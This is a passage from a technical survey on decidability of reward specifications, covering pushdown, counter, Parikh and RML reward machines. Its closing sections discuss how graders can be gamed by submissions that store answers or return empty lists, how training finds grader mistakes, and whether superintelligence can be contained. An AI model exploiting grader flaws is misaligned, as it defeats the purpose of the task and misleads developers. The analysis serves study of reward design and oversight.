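*Model Checking Temporal Properties of Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (Winkler, Gehnen and Katoen, 2021) extends the decidable case to all visibly pushdown specifications of infinite runs. Its example is a program that simulates an epidemic. Each infection is a procedure call, so the stack of pending calls records the chain of infection. A young person infects zero to three young people and zero to two elderly people, with each number equally likely. Elderly people have their own infection rates and die with probability 1%. One can then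 ask for the probability that a young person, infected through a chain of only young people, eventually infects an elderly person who dies.

Their algorithm combines the program and the specification on one stack and keeps only the moments after which the stack never drops below its current height. The transitions between these moments form a finite Markov chain, even though the stack has no height limit. The chain's transition probabilities come from polynomial equations like those for a fixed policy in a finite environment. For deterministic specifications, the algorithm decides in polynomial memory whether the probability reaches a threshold. Specifications in CaRet, a temporal logic that can refer to matching calls and returns, may require doubly exponential memory.

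If a trained policy chooses actions based on the current procedure's local state, fixing the policy turns a recursive environment into a random program of this kind. An auditor who knows the environment's probabilities can then check the policy against a visibly pushdown rule, even though no algorithm can find the best policy in general.

### Learning the automaton from queries

An agent without the specification could try to infer it. Alur and Madhusudan translate each run into a tree, where the node for a call has one branch for the events before its matching return and another for the return and everything after it. They prove that a set of runs is visibly pushdown exactly when a finite tree automaton can recognise the corresponding trees. Algorithms that learn tree automata from queries can therefore also learn visibly pushdown languages.

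Such a learner typically asks whether a given run earns the reward and whether its current guess is correct, and gets a counterexample if the guess is wrong. It must know the event types in advance to build the trees. Translating the learned tree automaton back gives a visibly pushdown automaton of polynomial size, but Alur and Madhusudan's translation can make it nondeterministic. Turning it into a reward machine may then require making it deterministic, which is an exponential step. An agent in a real environment is also limited to asking about runs it can produce there.

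## Reversal-bounded counters keep emptiness decidable but not certainty of success

Two counters can check "as many A's as B's, in any order", which a visibly pushdown automaton can't, but without restrictions they can also run any program. Ibarra (1978), in *Reversal-bounded multicounter machines and their decision problems*, studied a restriction that removes this power by letting each counter switch between rising and falling only a fixed number of times, however long the run is.

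A counter that takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 has one reversal, since it switches from increasing to decreasing once and pauses don't count. The task "N A's, one B, then N C's" also needs only one reversal. Simulating a program needs many more, because it involves repeatedly moving units from one counter to the other and back.

A designer can specify "as many A's as B's" with two counters that each reverse only once. One counts the A's and the other counts the B's until an event "done" ends the task. The machine then lowers both together by silent transitions and gives the reward if they reach 0 at the same moment. The silent transitions always end because the counters are falling. A single counter that stores the difference would reverse at almost every event of the run ABABAB.

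### From runs to linear equations

Emptiness is decidable for machines with reversal-bounded counters because an algorithm can reason about how many times each event occurs instead of searching through runs.

If a counter reverses more than once, the algorithm can replace it with counters that each reverse at most once, by moving its value into a fresh counter before each new rise. Each counter then goes through at most four stages: still at 0, rising, falling, and back at 0. The stage determines the result of every zero test, so the algorithm can store the stages in the control state and drop the counters. With k counters, this multiplies the number of control states by up to 4ᵏ.

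A path through the new finite automaton may put a counter in the wrong stage, for example by treating it as empty too early. The path is a real run of the original machine if two conditions hold:

- For each counter that ends "back at 0", the increments equal the decrements.
- For each counter that ends "falling", the increments exceed the decrements.

Both conditions concern totals, so it is enough to know how often a path uses each transition. These counts satisfy linear equations because a path enters every state as often as it leaves it, apart from one extra exit at the start and one extra entry at the end. Conversely, by Euler's theorem on walks through graphs, any whole numbers that satisfy these equations are the counts of some path, provided the transitions used are connected. The machine can therefore give a reward exactly when one of finitely many systems of linear equations and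 inequalities has a solution in whole numbers, which an algorithm can decide.

Suppose a specification rewards runs with as many A's as B's, and a finite rule requires one A at the start, after which A's come in pairs and B's in groups of four. A run with x pairs of A's and y groups of B's has 1 + 2x A's and 4y B's. The first number is odd and the second is even, so no run earns the reward. If the B's come in threes instead, the equation 1 + 2x = 3y has the solution x = y = 1, and the run A, AA, BBB earns the reward.

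### Parikh automata and what an auditor can check

The Parikh image of a run lists how often each event occurs in it. The runs ABBA and AABB both have the image (2, 2). A Parikh automaton is a finite automaton with counters that never decrease and don't affect its moves. It accepts if it ends in an accepting state and the final counts lie in a given semilinear set. A semilinear set is a finite union of sets, each formed by adding any number of copies of certain vectors to a starting vector. For example, the pairs (n, n) form a semilinear set, with starting vector (0, 0) and copies of (1, 1).

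*Parikh Automata over Infinite Words* (Guha, Jecker and colleagues, 2022) credits Felix Klaedtke and Harald Rueß with introducing Parikh automata and proving that they recognise the same languages as reversal-bounded counter machines. The paper gives the example "more A's than B's and more A's than C's", which a Parikh automaton can check but no pushdown automaton can. Deciding whether a Parikh automaton accepts any word is NP-complete.

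For deterministic machines, an auditor can also check whether a new specification rewards only runs that the old one rewarded. *Counter Machines* (Ibarra, Su and colleagues, 2000) proves that containment and equivalence are both decidable for these machines. Both are undecidable for nondeterministic machines, even with a single counter that reverses once. Emptiness remains decidable even if one counter may reverse without limit.

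The same restriction doesn't keep emptiness decidable for machines with two stacks. According to *Reversal-bounded multipushdown machines*, nondeterministic two-stack machines can recognise every recursively enumerable language, even if each stack switches from pushing to popping only once. A stack preserves the order in which symbols were pushed, so totals alone don't describe its contents.

Decidability also requires that the machine compare its counters only a limited number of times. Ibarra and colleagues consider a machine with three counters, T, C₁ and C₂, that never decrease. The machine may test at any time whether T = C₁ or T = C₂. Whether such a machine halts is undecidable, because the differences C₁ − T and C₂ − T can act as two ordinary counters. To subtract 1 from the second difference, the machine adds 1 to both T and C₁, which leaves the first difference unchanged. Testing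 whether T = C₂ checks whether the second difference is zero.

### Opponents are no longer easy

The agent's problem with a stack was decidable against an opponent but undecidable in a random environment. Parikh conditions make the problem undecidable against an opponent as well.

Guha and colleagues study games without end in which the opponent and the agent take turns to pick letters. The agent wins if the resulting infinite word meets the condition. For deterministic automata, they prove the following:

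| When the state and counts must meet the condition | Can any run succeed? | Does every run of a given finite system succeed? | Can the agent force success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| at some point (reachability) | NP-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| at every point (safety) | undecidable | coNP-complete | undecidable |
| infinitely often (Büchi) | NP-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| from some point on (co-Büchi) | undecidable | coNP-complete | undecidable |

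The games are also undecidable for nondeterministic automata of all four types. In a later summary, *Deterministic Parikh automata on infinite words* (2024) reports the same pattern for emptiness and adds several newer types of automaton with decidable emptiness.

The last column follows from the others. If only one player has a choice, the game amounts to asking whether some word meets the condition or whether all words do, and for each type at least one of these questions is undecidable.

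A safety condition is hard to analyse because it compares the counts after every event. Suppose a word lists the steps of a two-counter program, and the automaton counts the increments and decrements of each of the program's counters. The condition can require that the latest step is consistent with these totals and that the program hasn't halted. Some word meets the condition at every point exactly when the program runs forever.

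In a task with a definite end, the automaton compares the totals only once. This is not enough to make the agent's problem decidable, because a random ending has much the same effect as a check after every event.

### Checking the last claim at random

The following is a construction, not a theorem quoted from the literature, although a published proof uses the same idea.

A program P operates on two counters x and y, both initially 0. At each step the agent announces P's next operation, which is adding 1 to a counter, subtracting 1 from it, or reporting that it is 0 or above 0. The reward automaton tracks P's current instruction in its control state, and the agent loses at once if its announcement doesn't fit that instruction. The automaton has four counters of its own, which separately record the announced increments of x, decrements of x, increments of y and decrements of y.

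After each announcement the environment flips a coin and stops the run with probability 1/2. The automaton then checks the agent's last claim:

| Last announcement | The check passes if |
|---|---|
| add 1 to x | always |
| subtract 1 from x | the increments of x are at least as many as the decrements |
| x is 0 | the increments equal the decrements |
| x is above 0 | the increments exceed the decrements |

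The rules for y are the same. To compare two totals, the automaton lowers both counters together until one reaches 0, so every counter reverses at most once. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the check passes and nothing if the check fails or if P halts before the environment stops the run.

Suppose P adds 1 to x, subtracts 1 from x, and then halts if x is 0 or starts again if x is above 0. An honest agent loses if it makes all three announcements and reaches the end of the program before a coin stops the run, which happens with probability 1/8. A dishonest agent could avoid halting by claiming at the third step that x is above 0. But the environment stops the run right after that claim with probability 1/8, and the check then fails because x was incremented once and decremented once, so the agent still loses with probability at least 1/8.

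The same reasoning applies to every program P. If the agent's first false claim comes at step n, all the totals before it are correct, and the agent is caught with probability at least 1/2ⁿ. If P halts after T steps, the agent's best probability of success is exactly 1 − 1/2ᵀ. If P never halts, an agent that makes only true claims succeeds with probability 1, because every check passes and the coin eventually stops the run. The agent can succeed with probability 1 if and only if P never halts, so no algorithm can decide whether certain success is possible.

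Honesty is the best policy in this game for every program P, and the agent only has to run P to know what to announce. But no algorithm can decide for every P whether this policy is certain to succeed. If P halts after 1,000 steps, the policy fails about once in 10³⁰¹ runs, which is too rare for testing to reveal.

The optimal value is also easy to approximate. If P is still running after ten steps, the value lies between 1 − 1/1,024 and 1. The same method works whenever a planner can compute an upper bound on the probability that a run is still going after n steps, and this bound shrinks to 0 as n grows. The planner then solves a finite problem, as it does under discounting.

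With different rewards, the threshold question is undecidable under discounting as well. Let γ = 0.9, and let the automaton give a reward of 0.05 for each announcement, followed by a final reward of 0.5 for a passed check, 0 for a failed one, or 1 if P halts. If P runs forever, an honest agent's expected return is 0.5. If P halts after T steps, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45ᵀ. A false claim can't raise the value above 0.5 when P runs forever, because the agent is as likely to be caught immediately as to get away with it, and would lose as much in the first case as it could gain in the second. The value therefore exceeds 0.5 exactly when P halts.

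### Published results on chance and totals

The closest published theorem is in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014), which concerns MDPs whose actions add positive or negative whole numbers to several running sums. For each sum, the policy must have at least a given probability of reaching a target with that sum at or below a given limit. The paper proves that whether such a policy exists is undecidable for four sums, even when every limit is 0 and every required probability is 1.

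Its proof also has the agent announce the steps of a two-counter program. The four sums hold the values of the two program counters and their negatives. When the agent subtracts from a counter, the environment continues the simulation, lets the agent escape to the target, or checks the counter, each with probability 1/3. During a check, the agent may lower every sum except the one being tested. An agent that announces the steps correctly succeeds with probability 1 if and only if the program never halts.

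This theorem applies directly to Parikh conditions. If four conditions each hold with probability 1, all four hold together with probability 1, and a single Parikh condition on the final totals can express them all.

Neither this theorem nor the construction above shows that the optimal value is hard to approximate, and both leave the question open for environments where the agent can postpone the end indefinitely. In those environments, as with a stack, a planner can keep improving its lower bound without a rule for when to stop.

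A partial answer is possible if the totals are discounted, so that later events count for less. For conditions on such sums, *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* gives an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". It answers "unknown" only within a band around the limits, and the user can make this band as narrow as desired. Removing the band entirely would solve the long-open problem of deciding whether a given fraction equals a sum of distinct powers of the discount factor.

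*Qualitative Analysis of VASS-Induced MDPs* (Abdulla, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2015) studies MDPs in which a move is blocked if it would make a counter negative. Most questions about reaching a control state with certainty, or with probability 1, are undecidable for these MDPs too. Some become decidable if only the agent, or only the environment, can change the counters.

Totals are easier to analyse when a process involves no choices. *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) studies random processes that accumulate a single non-negative quantity, such as the minutes passengers spend in airport security. An airport may want to know whether 99.999% of passengers reach the gate within 30 minutes, which the average time doesn't reveal. The paper shows that such questions are decidable with polynomial memory, and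 probably with less. The proof counts the paths with given totals by using the link between paths and Euler's theorem.

### Which everyday rewards fit

Many practical counting rewards compare totals once, at the end of a task, and so belong to the decidable class for emptiness. Others need comparisons throughout the run:

| Reward | Memory | Is emptiness decidable for this kind of memory? |
|---|---|---|
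| Finish the job on at most 50 units of energy | one count, capped at 51 | yes |
| Load and unload equally many parcels by the end of the shift | two rising counts, compared once | yes |
| Visit the kitchen more often than the lab and more often than the bathroom | three rising counts, compared once | yes |
| Never unload an empty truck, and meet several daily totals | one unrestricted counter and several rising counts | yes |
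| Get a point whenever the kitchen count equals the lab count or the bathroom count | three rising counts, compared repeatedly | no |
| Get a point whenever either of two trucks becomes empty | two unrestricted counters | no |

A "no" concerns the whole class, and the two rewards listed with it are plainly possible to earn.

Fixed budgets are the easiest case for planning. Used energy never comes back, so once a count exceeds its limit, its exact value no longer matters. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* uses this to build a finite product and decide whether some policy meets several budgets with the required probabilities. For the office grid and two budgets of 50 units, the product has at most 108 × 52² = 292,032 states. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) studies budget constraints that combine several inequalities on one cost with "and", "or" and "not".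 Even a single limit makes the problem PSPACE-hard, because a limit with a few digits can require a very large product.

The reward can also be a count. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) gives the number n in "n A's, then n B's" as a possible reward for a whole run. A counter with one reversal can measure n, and the paper's fixed time horizon limits how large n can be.

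For learning, the designer should store only the counts the task needs. If a count only rises, Q-learning can revisit an earlier value only after a restart. Extra counts also enlarge the Q-table. Checking for "as many A's as B's", with up to 100 of each, requires 10,201 combinations for every environment state if the table is indexed by both counts, but 201 if it is indexed by their difference.

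## Rewards that store data: the Runtime Monitoring Language

The automata discussed so far read events from a finite list that the designer fixes in advance. Some tasks depend on a value that becomes known only during the run. For example, a robot may have to move south as far as it earlier moved north. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, build reward machines that read such values from events, store them and compare them later.

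Software engineers use the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) to check a running program against a specification. A program called a monitor does the checking as events arrive. In an RML reward machine, the agent's reward depends on the monitor's output.

### Terms that rewrite themselves

An event in RML is a small record, such as a move with direction "north" and distance 3. The pattern `move(x, y)` matches any move and stores its direction as x and its distance as y. Donnelly and colleagues specify the return trip like this:

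```
{let x, y; move(x, y)
   if (x = "north") move("south", y)
   else move("north", y)}
```

This expression, called a term, is the monitor's entire memory, and each event turns it into a new term. After a move north by 3, the term becomes `move("south", 3)`. A move south by 3 then completes the task, and any other event makes it fail. (The "else" also applies to moves east and west, after which the robot must go north. A real specification would have to exclude them.)

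A state of the product MDP pairs an environment state with a term. If distances range from 1 to 10, this specification has 23 terms: the original, ten that wait for a move south, ten that wait for a move north, one for success and one for failure. On the 108-cell office grid, the product has at most 2,484 states. A finite environment can produce only finitely many different events, so the product stays finite whenever a specification stores a fixed number of values.

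Arithmetic can make it infinite. Donnelly and colleagues specify "N A's, then N B's" with a stored number n:

```
Main = A<1>;
A<n> = a (A<n+1> ∨ B<n-1>);
B<n> = if (n > 0) b B<n-1> else b;
```

After N A's the term is `A<N+1> ∨ B<N-1>`, which is different for every N. Recursion without arithmetic can also keep producing new terms if it stores another value each time. For example, the official RML guide specifies a first-in, first-out queue whose term grows with every item in the queue. With only two possible values, a queue of ten items has 1,024 possible contents.

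The monitor simplifies terms as it runs. Franceschini's (2020) thesis *RML* proves the laws the monitor uses, such as that an empty term followed by φ is equivalent to φ. He wanted simplification to save time, but it also matters for learning. Without it, a queue that fills and empties might leave a longer term after each cycle, and Q-learning would treat each one as a new state.

### Scoring a run

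In Franceschini's benchmarks, the monitor took only 0.01 to 0.1 milliseconds per event. This time grew linearly with the number of items in a queue, but did not grow with the length of the run as long as the queue's size stayed bounded. The compiler also rejects definitions that would make the monitor loop without reading an event, so such loops can't delay the reward.

Part of this speed comes from a rule that when two parts of a term could match an event, the monitor takes the left one and never goes back to try the other. Ancona, Mascardi and Ferrando (2020) illustrate this in *Can determinism and compositionality coexist in RML?* with the term `a?(ab)?`, which means an optional a followed by an optional ab. As an ordinary regular expression, it accepts the run "ab". The RML monitor matches the first a with `a?`, after which it can only match another a, so it fails when b arrives. An agent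 that did what the designer intended could therefore get the penalty for failure.

Donnelly and colleagues argue that RML covers every finite reward machine because it has all the operators of regular expressions. Their argument has a gap, since these operators behave differently in RML. The conclusion is still correct, because a designer can write one RML definition for each state of a deterministic automaton, so that the monitor never has to choose. In *RML*, Ancona, Franceschini and colleagues report that the left-first rule and the simplifications make monitors significantly faster.

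### Verdicts that depend on the future

After each event, the monitor outputs one of four verdicts. Donnelly and colleagues define them by what could still happen:

| Verdict | Does the run so far satisfy the specification? | Which continuations satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| True | yes | all |
| Currently True | yes | not all |
| Currently False | no | at least one |
| False | no | none |

To choose between "Currently False" and "False", the monitor would have to solve the emptiness problem for the current term. To choose between "True" and "Currently True", it would have to determine whether the term accepts every continuation. For a finite automaton, a program can answer both questions for every state before the run starts. *Anticipatory Monitoring for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* calls a monitor's ability to give a verdict as soon as it is inevitable "anticipation". If a formula requires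 something impossible two steps from now, an anticipatory monitor reports the violation immediately, while a naive one takes two steps to report it.

No algorithm can do this for every RML term, because RML can run two-counter programs. Each instruction becomes one definition:

```
P1<x, y> = tick P2<x+1, y>;
P2<x, y> = if (x > 0) tick P3<x-1, y> else tick P4<x, y>;
```

The first line adds 1 to x. The second subtracts 1 from x if x is above 0 and otherwise jumps to another instruction. If the halting instruction is the empty term, some sequence of ticks satisfies the specification if and only if the program halts. While the program is running, the exact verdict is "Currently False" if it will eventually halt and "False" if it won't.

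Donnelly and colleagues leave the decidability of RML open, and Franceschini writes only that its ability to count "suggests" Turing-completeness. The translation above, which comes from neither work, shows that emptiness is undecidable for RML with arithmetic and conditions. Emptiness would remain undecidable without arithmetic as long as the language can describe queues, since a finite automaton with a queue can also run any program.

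The definitions are also limited to continuations that the environment can produce, so an exact verdict would require knowledge of the environment that a learning agent doesn't have.

In practice, the monitor works from the current term alone. It checks whether any rewriting rule applies to the new event, and Franceschini gives separate rules for whether a term allows the run to stop. According to the guide, the constant `all`, which accepts every continuation, allows the monitor to output "True". Together, these pieces suggest the following procedure:

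- If no rewriting rule applies, output "False".
- If the new term is `all`, output "True".
- Otherwise, output "Currently True" if the run may stop here and "Currently False" if it may not.

Each of these checks finishes, but the result doesn't always match the definitions. For example, the term `all none` describes any sequence of events followed by an event that can't occur. No finite run satisfies it, so the correct verdict is "False" from the start. But `all` can match every event that arrives, so a rewriting rule always applies and the procedure outputs "Currently False" forever.

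The main experiment of Donnelly and colleagues seems to show the same effect for "True". Its specification ends with a definition `D<n>` that turns into `all` once n is 0. After the last required event, every continuation is acceptable, so the verdict should be "True", but they report "Currently True". This is probably because the term is still `D<0>` at that point and becomes `all` only when the next event arrives.

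This approximation keeps the reward computable because it depends on the monitor's output, not on the exact verdict. But a penalty for failure may arrive late or never. In the experiments, the penalty for "False" was 40 points and γ was 0.9. If the monitor output "False" ten steps after a mistake that made failure inevitable, the penalty's discounted value at the time of the mistake would be only about 14 points.

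### What the experiments compared

Donnelly and colleagues tested their method in a version of LetterEnv, the grid that Bester and colleagues used for counting reward automata. In their version, the agent sees a number N from 1 to 10 when it visits A. It then has to visit B, C, and finally D N times. They used tabular Q-learning for all agents and ran each method 20 times for each N.

For N up to 3, the RML agent learned faster than a counting automaton with plain Q-learning and slower than one with counterfactual updates. For larger N, the counting automata failed because their tables had no entries for numbers above 3. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this limit arbitrarily. Seven more entries, each adding a different number to the counter, would have covered the whole experiment. The result therefore shows that RML saves the designer work, but not that it lets an agent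 learn tasks that a counting automaton can't handle. The learning speeds are also hard to compare, because the RML agent received 100 points for success and 10 for each change of term, while the agents using counting automata received 1 point for each step forward.

Another comparison tested whether the agent needs to see the term. RMLGym, an earlier system, also uses an RML monitor to calculate rewards but hides the term from the agent. With N fixed at 1, RMLGym didn't learn the task reliably in 1,000 training episodes, while the RML reward machine did. As in the coffee task, the agent's position alone doesn't show which move is right. The RML agent also learned the task without the points for changes of term, and reached consistent success slightly earlier than with them.

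These points can cause trouble when the set of terms is infinite. Suppose an agent can do either A or B at each step, and its task is to do N A's and then N B's, for any N it chooses. It gets 10 points each time the term changes and 100 for success. Every A changes the term, so the agent can keep earning points by doing A forever. With γ = 0.9, doing A forever is worth 100, which is less than the 109 for finishing after one A and one B. With γ = 0.95, doing A forever is worth 200 and finishing after one A and one B is worth only 114.5, so the agent's best policy is never to finish.

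Donnelly and colleagues also compare the size of specifications for conditional tasks, in which the agent visits A some number of times, then B, and then C if it visited A fewer than M times or D otherwise. The RML specification has the same size for every M, but they claim that a counting automaton needs about M branches because it can only test whether a counter is 0. The published RML specification for M = 3 mistakenly swaps C and D.

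This claim is wrong, because a single transition can add any fixed number to a counter. The automaton can add M − 1 at the first A and subtract 1 at each later A until the counter reaches 0. When B arrives, the counter is 0 exactly if the agent has visited A at least M times. For M = 3, the counter goes 2, 1, 0. One counter and a fixed number of control states are enough for every M. RML is still easier to read, since the designer can write the comparison directly.

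Donnelly and colleagues claim no convergence guarantee. They state that tabular learning may fail to converge when the set of terms is infinite, and that feeding the stored numbers to a neural network wouldn't restore the guarantee. They rely on experiments that need only finitely many terms. With N at most 10, the main task needs 33 memory states: one before A, ten after A, ten after B, ten for the number of D's left, one for success and one for failure. A finite reward machine of that size could give the same rewards, and the usual convergence theorem would apply to it.

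### Other ways to store data

Several related formalisms give up some of RML's power and keep more of the guarantees:

| Formalism | What it remembers | Is emptiness decidable? | Product with a finite environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register automaton | a fixed number of values copied from events | yes | finite |
| First-order reward machine | a control state | yes, for a fixed finite set of objects | finite |
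| Numeric reward machine | a control state | yes | finite |
| Quantitative monitor | a control state and registers updated by min, max and 1 − x | yes, for finitely many input values | finite |
| RML reward machine | a term that can grow and do arithmetic | no | can be infinite |

Register automata, which Michael Kaminski and Nissim Francez introduced in 1994, are the closest match for the return trip. They can copy a value into a register and test whether two values are equal, but they can't calculate with values. This restriction makes emptiness decidable even if events can carry infinitely many different values. An automaton with k registers holds at most k values at a time, so among any k + 1 values, at least one is not in a register. Whenever a run uses a value that matches no register, a program can replace it with one of the k + 1 values that no register holds, and the automaton will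 behave the same way. A search therefore only needs to cover runs that use k + 1 values, or two for the return trip. For deterministic register automata, an auditor can also check whether a new specification rewards only what the old one did, by running both together and searching with enough values for all their registers.

First-order reward machines (Ardon et al., 2025) use first-order logic for their transition conditions, so a designer can write "some box is open" without listing the boxes. If the environment has a fixed finite set of objects, a program can expand each such condition into a list and get an ordinary finite reward machine. Numeric reward machines (Levina et al., 2024) keep true-or-false transition conditions but base the reward on the distance to the goal. If the environment state determines this distance, the machine needs no additional memory.

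*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) measures how well a run satisfies a temporal formula on a scale from 0 to 1. For "eventually p", a register keeps the highest value of p so far, and for "always p", it keeps the lowest. The agent receives this value at every step instead of a single reward at the end.

These registers can't count, because taking minimums and maximums never creates a new number and 1 − x only adds the complement of each existing one. If the environment produces m different values, a register can hold at most 2m + 2 different values, including 0 and 1. The product is finite, so all the guarantees for finite reward machines apply to it.

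However, the product must include the registers. Adalat and Belardinelli's definition pairs the environment state only with the monitor's control state, which changes in the same way whatever the agent does. Suppose the formula is "eventually p", and two agents stand in the same cell, where p is 0.1. One has already visited a cell where p was 0.8, so it receives a reward of 0.8, while the other receives 0.1. Adalat and Belardinelli's theorem that a policy needs only the environment state and the control state therefore fails as stated, but adding the registers repairs it.

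In experiments on 11 of 12 standard environments, agents with quantitative monitors completed more of the task on average than agents with true-or-false monitors. The largest difference was in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Agents with quantitative monitors completed 95% of that task on average, compared with 5% for agents with true-or-false monitors. The quantitative specification for Acrobot also rewarded upward speed, so the finer scale doesn't explain the whole difference. In Frozen Lake, a small grid world, agents with the true-or-false monitor did better, with 62% against 59%.

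## Does worst-case undecidability matter for training AI systems?

Any program can serve as a reward specification, and developers train language models with such rewards. For example, a model writes code, and a grader runs unit tests on it and gives a reward if they pass. Unit tests are short programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. No algorithm can decide for every reward program whether it will ever give a reward, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. How much this matters in practice depends on which of the four questions a developer needs to answer.

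### How a program gives a reward

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a typical grader, the one used in SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The model gets the report or request and the old code, and has to change the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct change, while the other already passes and should still pass. The model solves the task only if every test passes. SWE-bench is used to evaluate models, but a developer could use the same kind of grader to give a training reward of 1 or 0.

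The model's code may contain an endless loop, so a grader needs a time limit. Suppose the reward is 1 if all tests pass within T steps and 0 otherwise. The grader can compute this reward for any submission by running the tests for at most T steps. The limit changes the specification, as a cap on a counter does, because a correct program that needs more than T steps gets a reward of 0. If the limit is in seconds, the reward can also depend on how busy the computer is.

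The model needs a limit too. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that language-model software stops generating text after a fixed number of steps, even if the model hasn't produced its end marker. An agent program that calls the model in a loop can still run forever, so the outer loop needs its own limit.

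With these limits, evaluation always ends, and it is the problem developers need to solve most often, once for every attempt. They adjust the model to raise its average reward, without computing an optimal policy, and stop when the gains no longer justify the cost. Lin and Zhang's learning theorem covers rewards of this kind, but it requires far too many episodes to be much help in deciding how long to train a language model.

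The emptiness problem is usually easy here. The developer runs the original human fix, and if it passes the tests, the reward can be earned. It is much harder to find out whether a submission can pass the tests without doing the task.

### Finite machines and rare cases

One argument against worrying about undecidability is that real computers have finite memory. A computer with M bits has 2ᴹ possible states. If a deterministic program receives no new input and is still running after 2ᴹ steps, it has been in some state twice and will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable for any real computer.

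Another argument is that the hard cases rarely come up. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Engineers hardly ever have to wonder whether their programs halt, and have even proved that an operating system is correctly implemented.

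Approximate answers may also be enough. Training doesn't require an exactly optimal policy, and a fixed horizon or a discount factor makes it possible to approximate the optimal value. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that perfect containment of a superintelligence is impossible, but even it accepts that an approximate method could, in the best case, have an arbitrarily small error rate.

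Finite memory makes the problem decidable in principle, but checking every state can still take too long. Two 64-bit counters have 2¹²⁸ combinations of values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a program that checked a billion per second would need about 10²² years. A computer with one megabit of memory has 2 to the power of a million states. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the number to check is closer to 2⁸⁰, but even that would take a million computers about 38 years at a billion states per second each.

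Melo and colleagues also say that checking a finite computer requires a much larger one, but about twice the memory is enough to check whether it halts. The checker only has to store the computer's current state and count its steps. The obstacle is time, because the count can reach 2ᴹ.

No checker can correctly predict every program's result much faster than running the program. Suppose a checker H could always predict, in far fewer than T steps, whether a program will accept its own text within T steps. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of what H predicts. D would finish within T steps, so H would be wrong about it. This limit doesn't affect scoring a single submission, which requires running the tests anyway, but it does matter for questions about all possible submissions, because the developer can't run every case.

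A program with too many states to check one by one may still have a short proof, because a proof can cover many states at once. For pushdown reward machines, the emptiness algorithm needs only 21 triples to analyse a run of two million events. Similarly, a short proof by induction can show that a program handles "N A's, one B, then N C's" correctly for every N that fits in its 64-bit counter.

How rare hard cases are depends on how they arise. A grader that makes mistakes on one program in a billion may be excellent for programs that people write, but training searches for whatever earns a reward, including the grader's mistakes. The office robot with a capped counter, for example, learned to take far more shortcuts than the cap could count.

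### Why no grader is perfect

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts lists of any length. A grader that tests three fixed lists would also reward a function that has stored the answers for those three lists. A grader that checks only whether the output is in order would reward a function that always returns an empty list. A grader that also checks whether the output has the same items as the input, and tests 10,000 random lists of up to 100 items, would still reward a function that fails only on longer lists.

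More tests reduce the problem but can't remove it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs compute a function with a given property and others don't, no algorithm can always decide which programs have the property (Rice's theorem). Sorting every list correctly is such a property, so a grader that always finishes must misjudge some programs. It must misjudge infinitely many, because a list of exceptions could correct any finite number of mistakes.

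The designer can still choose which kind of mistake the grader makes. For example, a grader could require each submission to include a proof that the function sorts every list, since checking a finished proof is a routine computation. This grader would never reward a wrong function, but it would reject correct functions whose proofs are missing or too hard to find.

With a time limit and a maximum list length, Rice's theorem no longer applies, and the grader could in principle try every list. But there are 2¹²⁸ possible lists of just two 64-bit numbers, far too many to try.

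### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several papers use undecidability to draw much broader conclusions about AI. Alfonseca and colleagues consider a function Harm(R, D) that returns whether a program R will harm people, given the state of the world D as input. They describe a program that runs an arbitrary program T, harmless in itself, and then calls a routine that harms people. This program harms people exactly when T halts, so an algorithm for Harm would solve the halting problem. To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program on any input and that it has at least one harmful action available.

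CSER replies that developers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and can build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Yampolskiy (2020) is pessimistic about containing powerful AI, but he also says in *On Controllability of AI* that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

The first part of CSER's reply isn't enough, because a single, fixed program can run any program given to it as input, and it may then be undecidable which inputs lead to harm. The second part is stronger, and one can extend it to machines that run arbitrary programs, since even these may be safe. For example, a Python interpreter that can only print text on a screen can run any program, but it can't unlock a door. The proof requires a machine whose harmful action depends on the result of an arbitrary computation.

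The proof also relies on a demanding definition of containment, under which the controller must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocks everything is easy to program, and so is one that allows only runs with a valid safety proof. Both are safe, but they also block harmless runs. The theorem therefore shows that blocking every harmful run requires giving up some usefulness, but it doesn't establish how much.

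Alfonseca and colleagues object that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs. They argue that a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or poverty would be written in a Turing-complete language and take in the state of the world. But engineers write verified operating systems in Turing-complete languages too, so the language doesn't determine how hard a particular program is to analyse. CSER does accept that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and considers this a major source of risk.

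*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (2026) makes the broader claim, based on the theorems of Gödel and Turing, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But an individual system can be very expressive and still have many provable properties.

### Machines built to halt

Melo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to alignment. They assume a computable judge function that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. No verifier can decide for every model whether it is aligned, by the same self-reference argument as for the halting problem.

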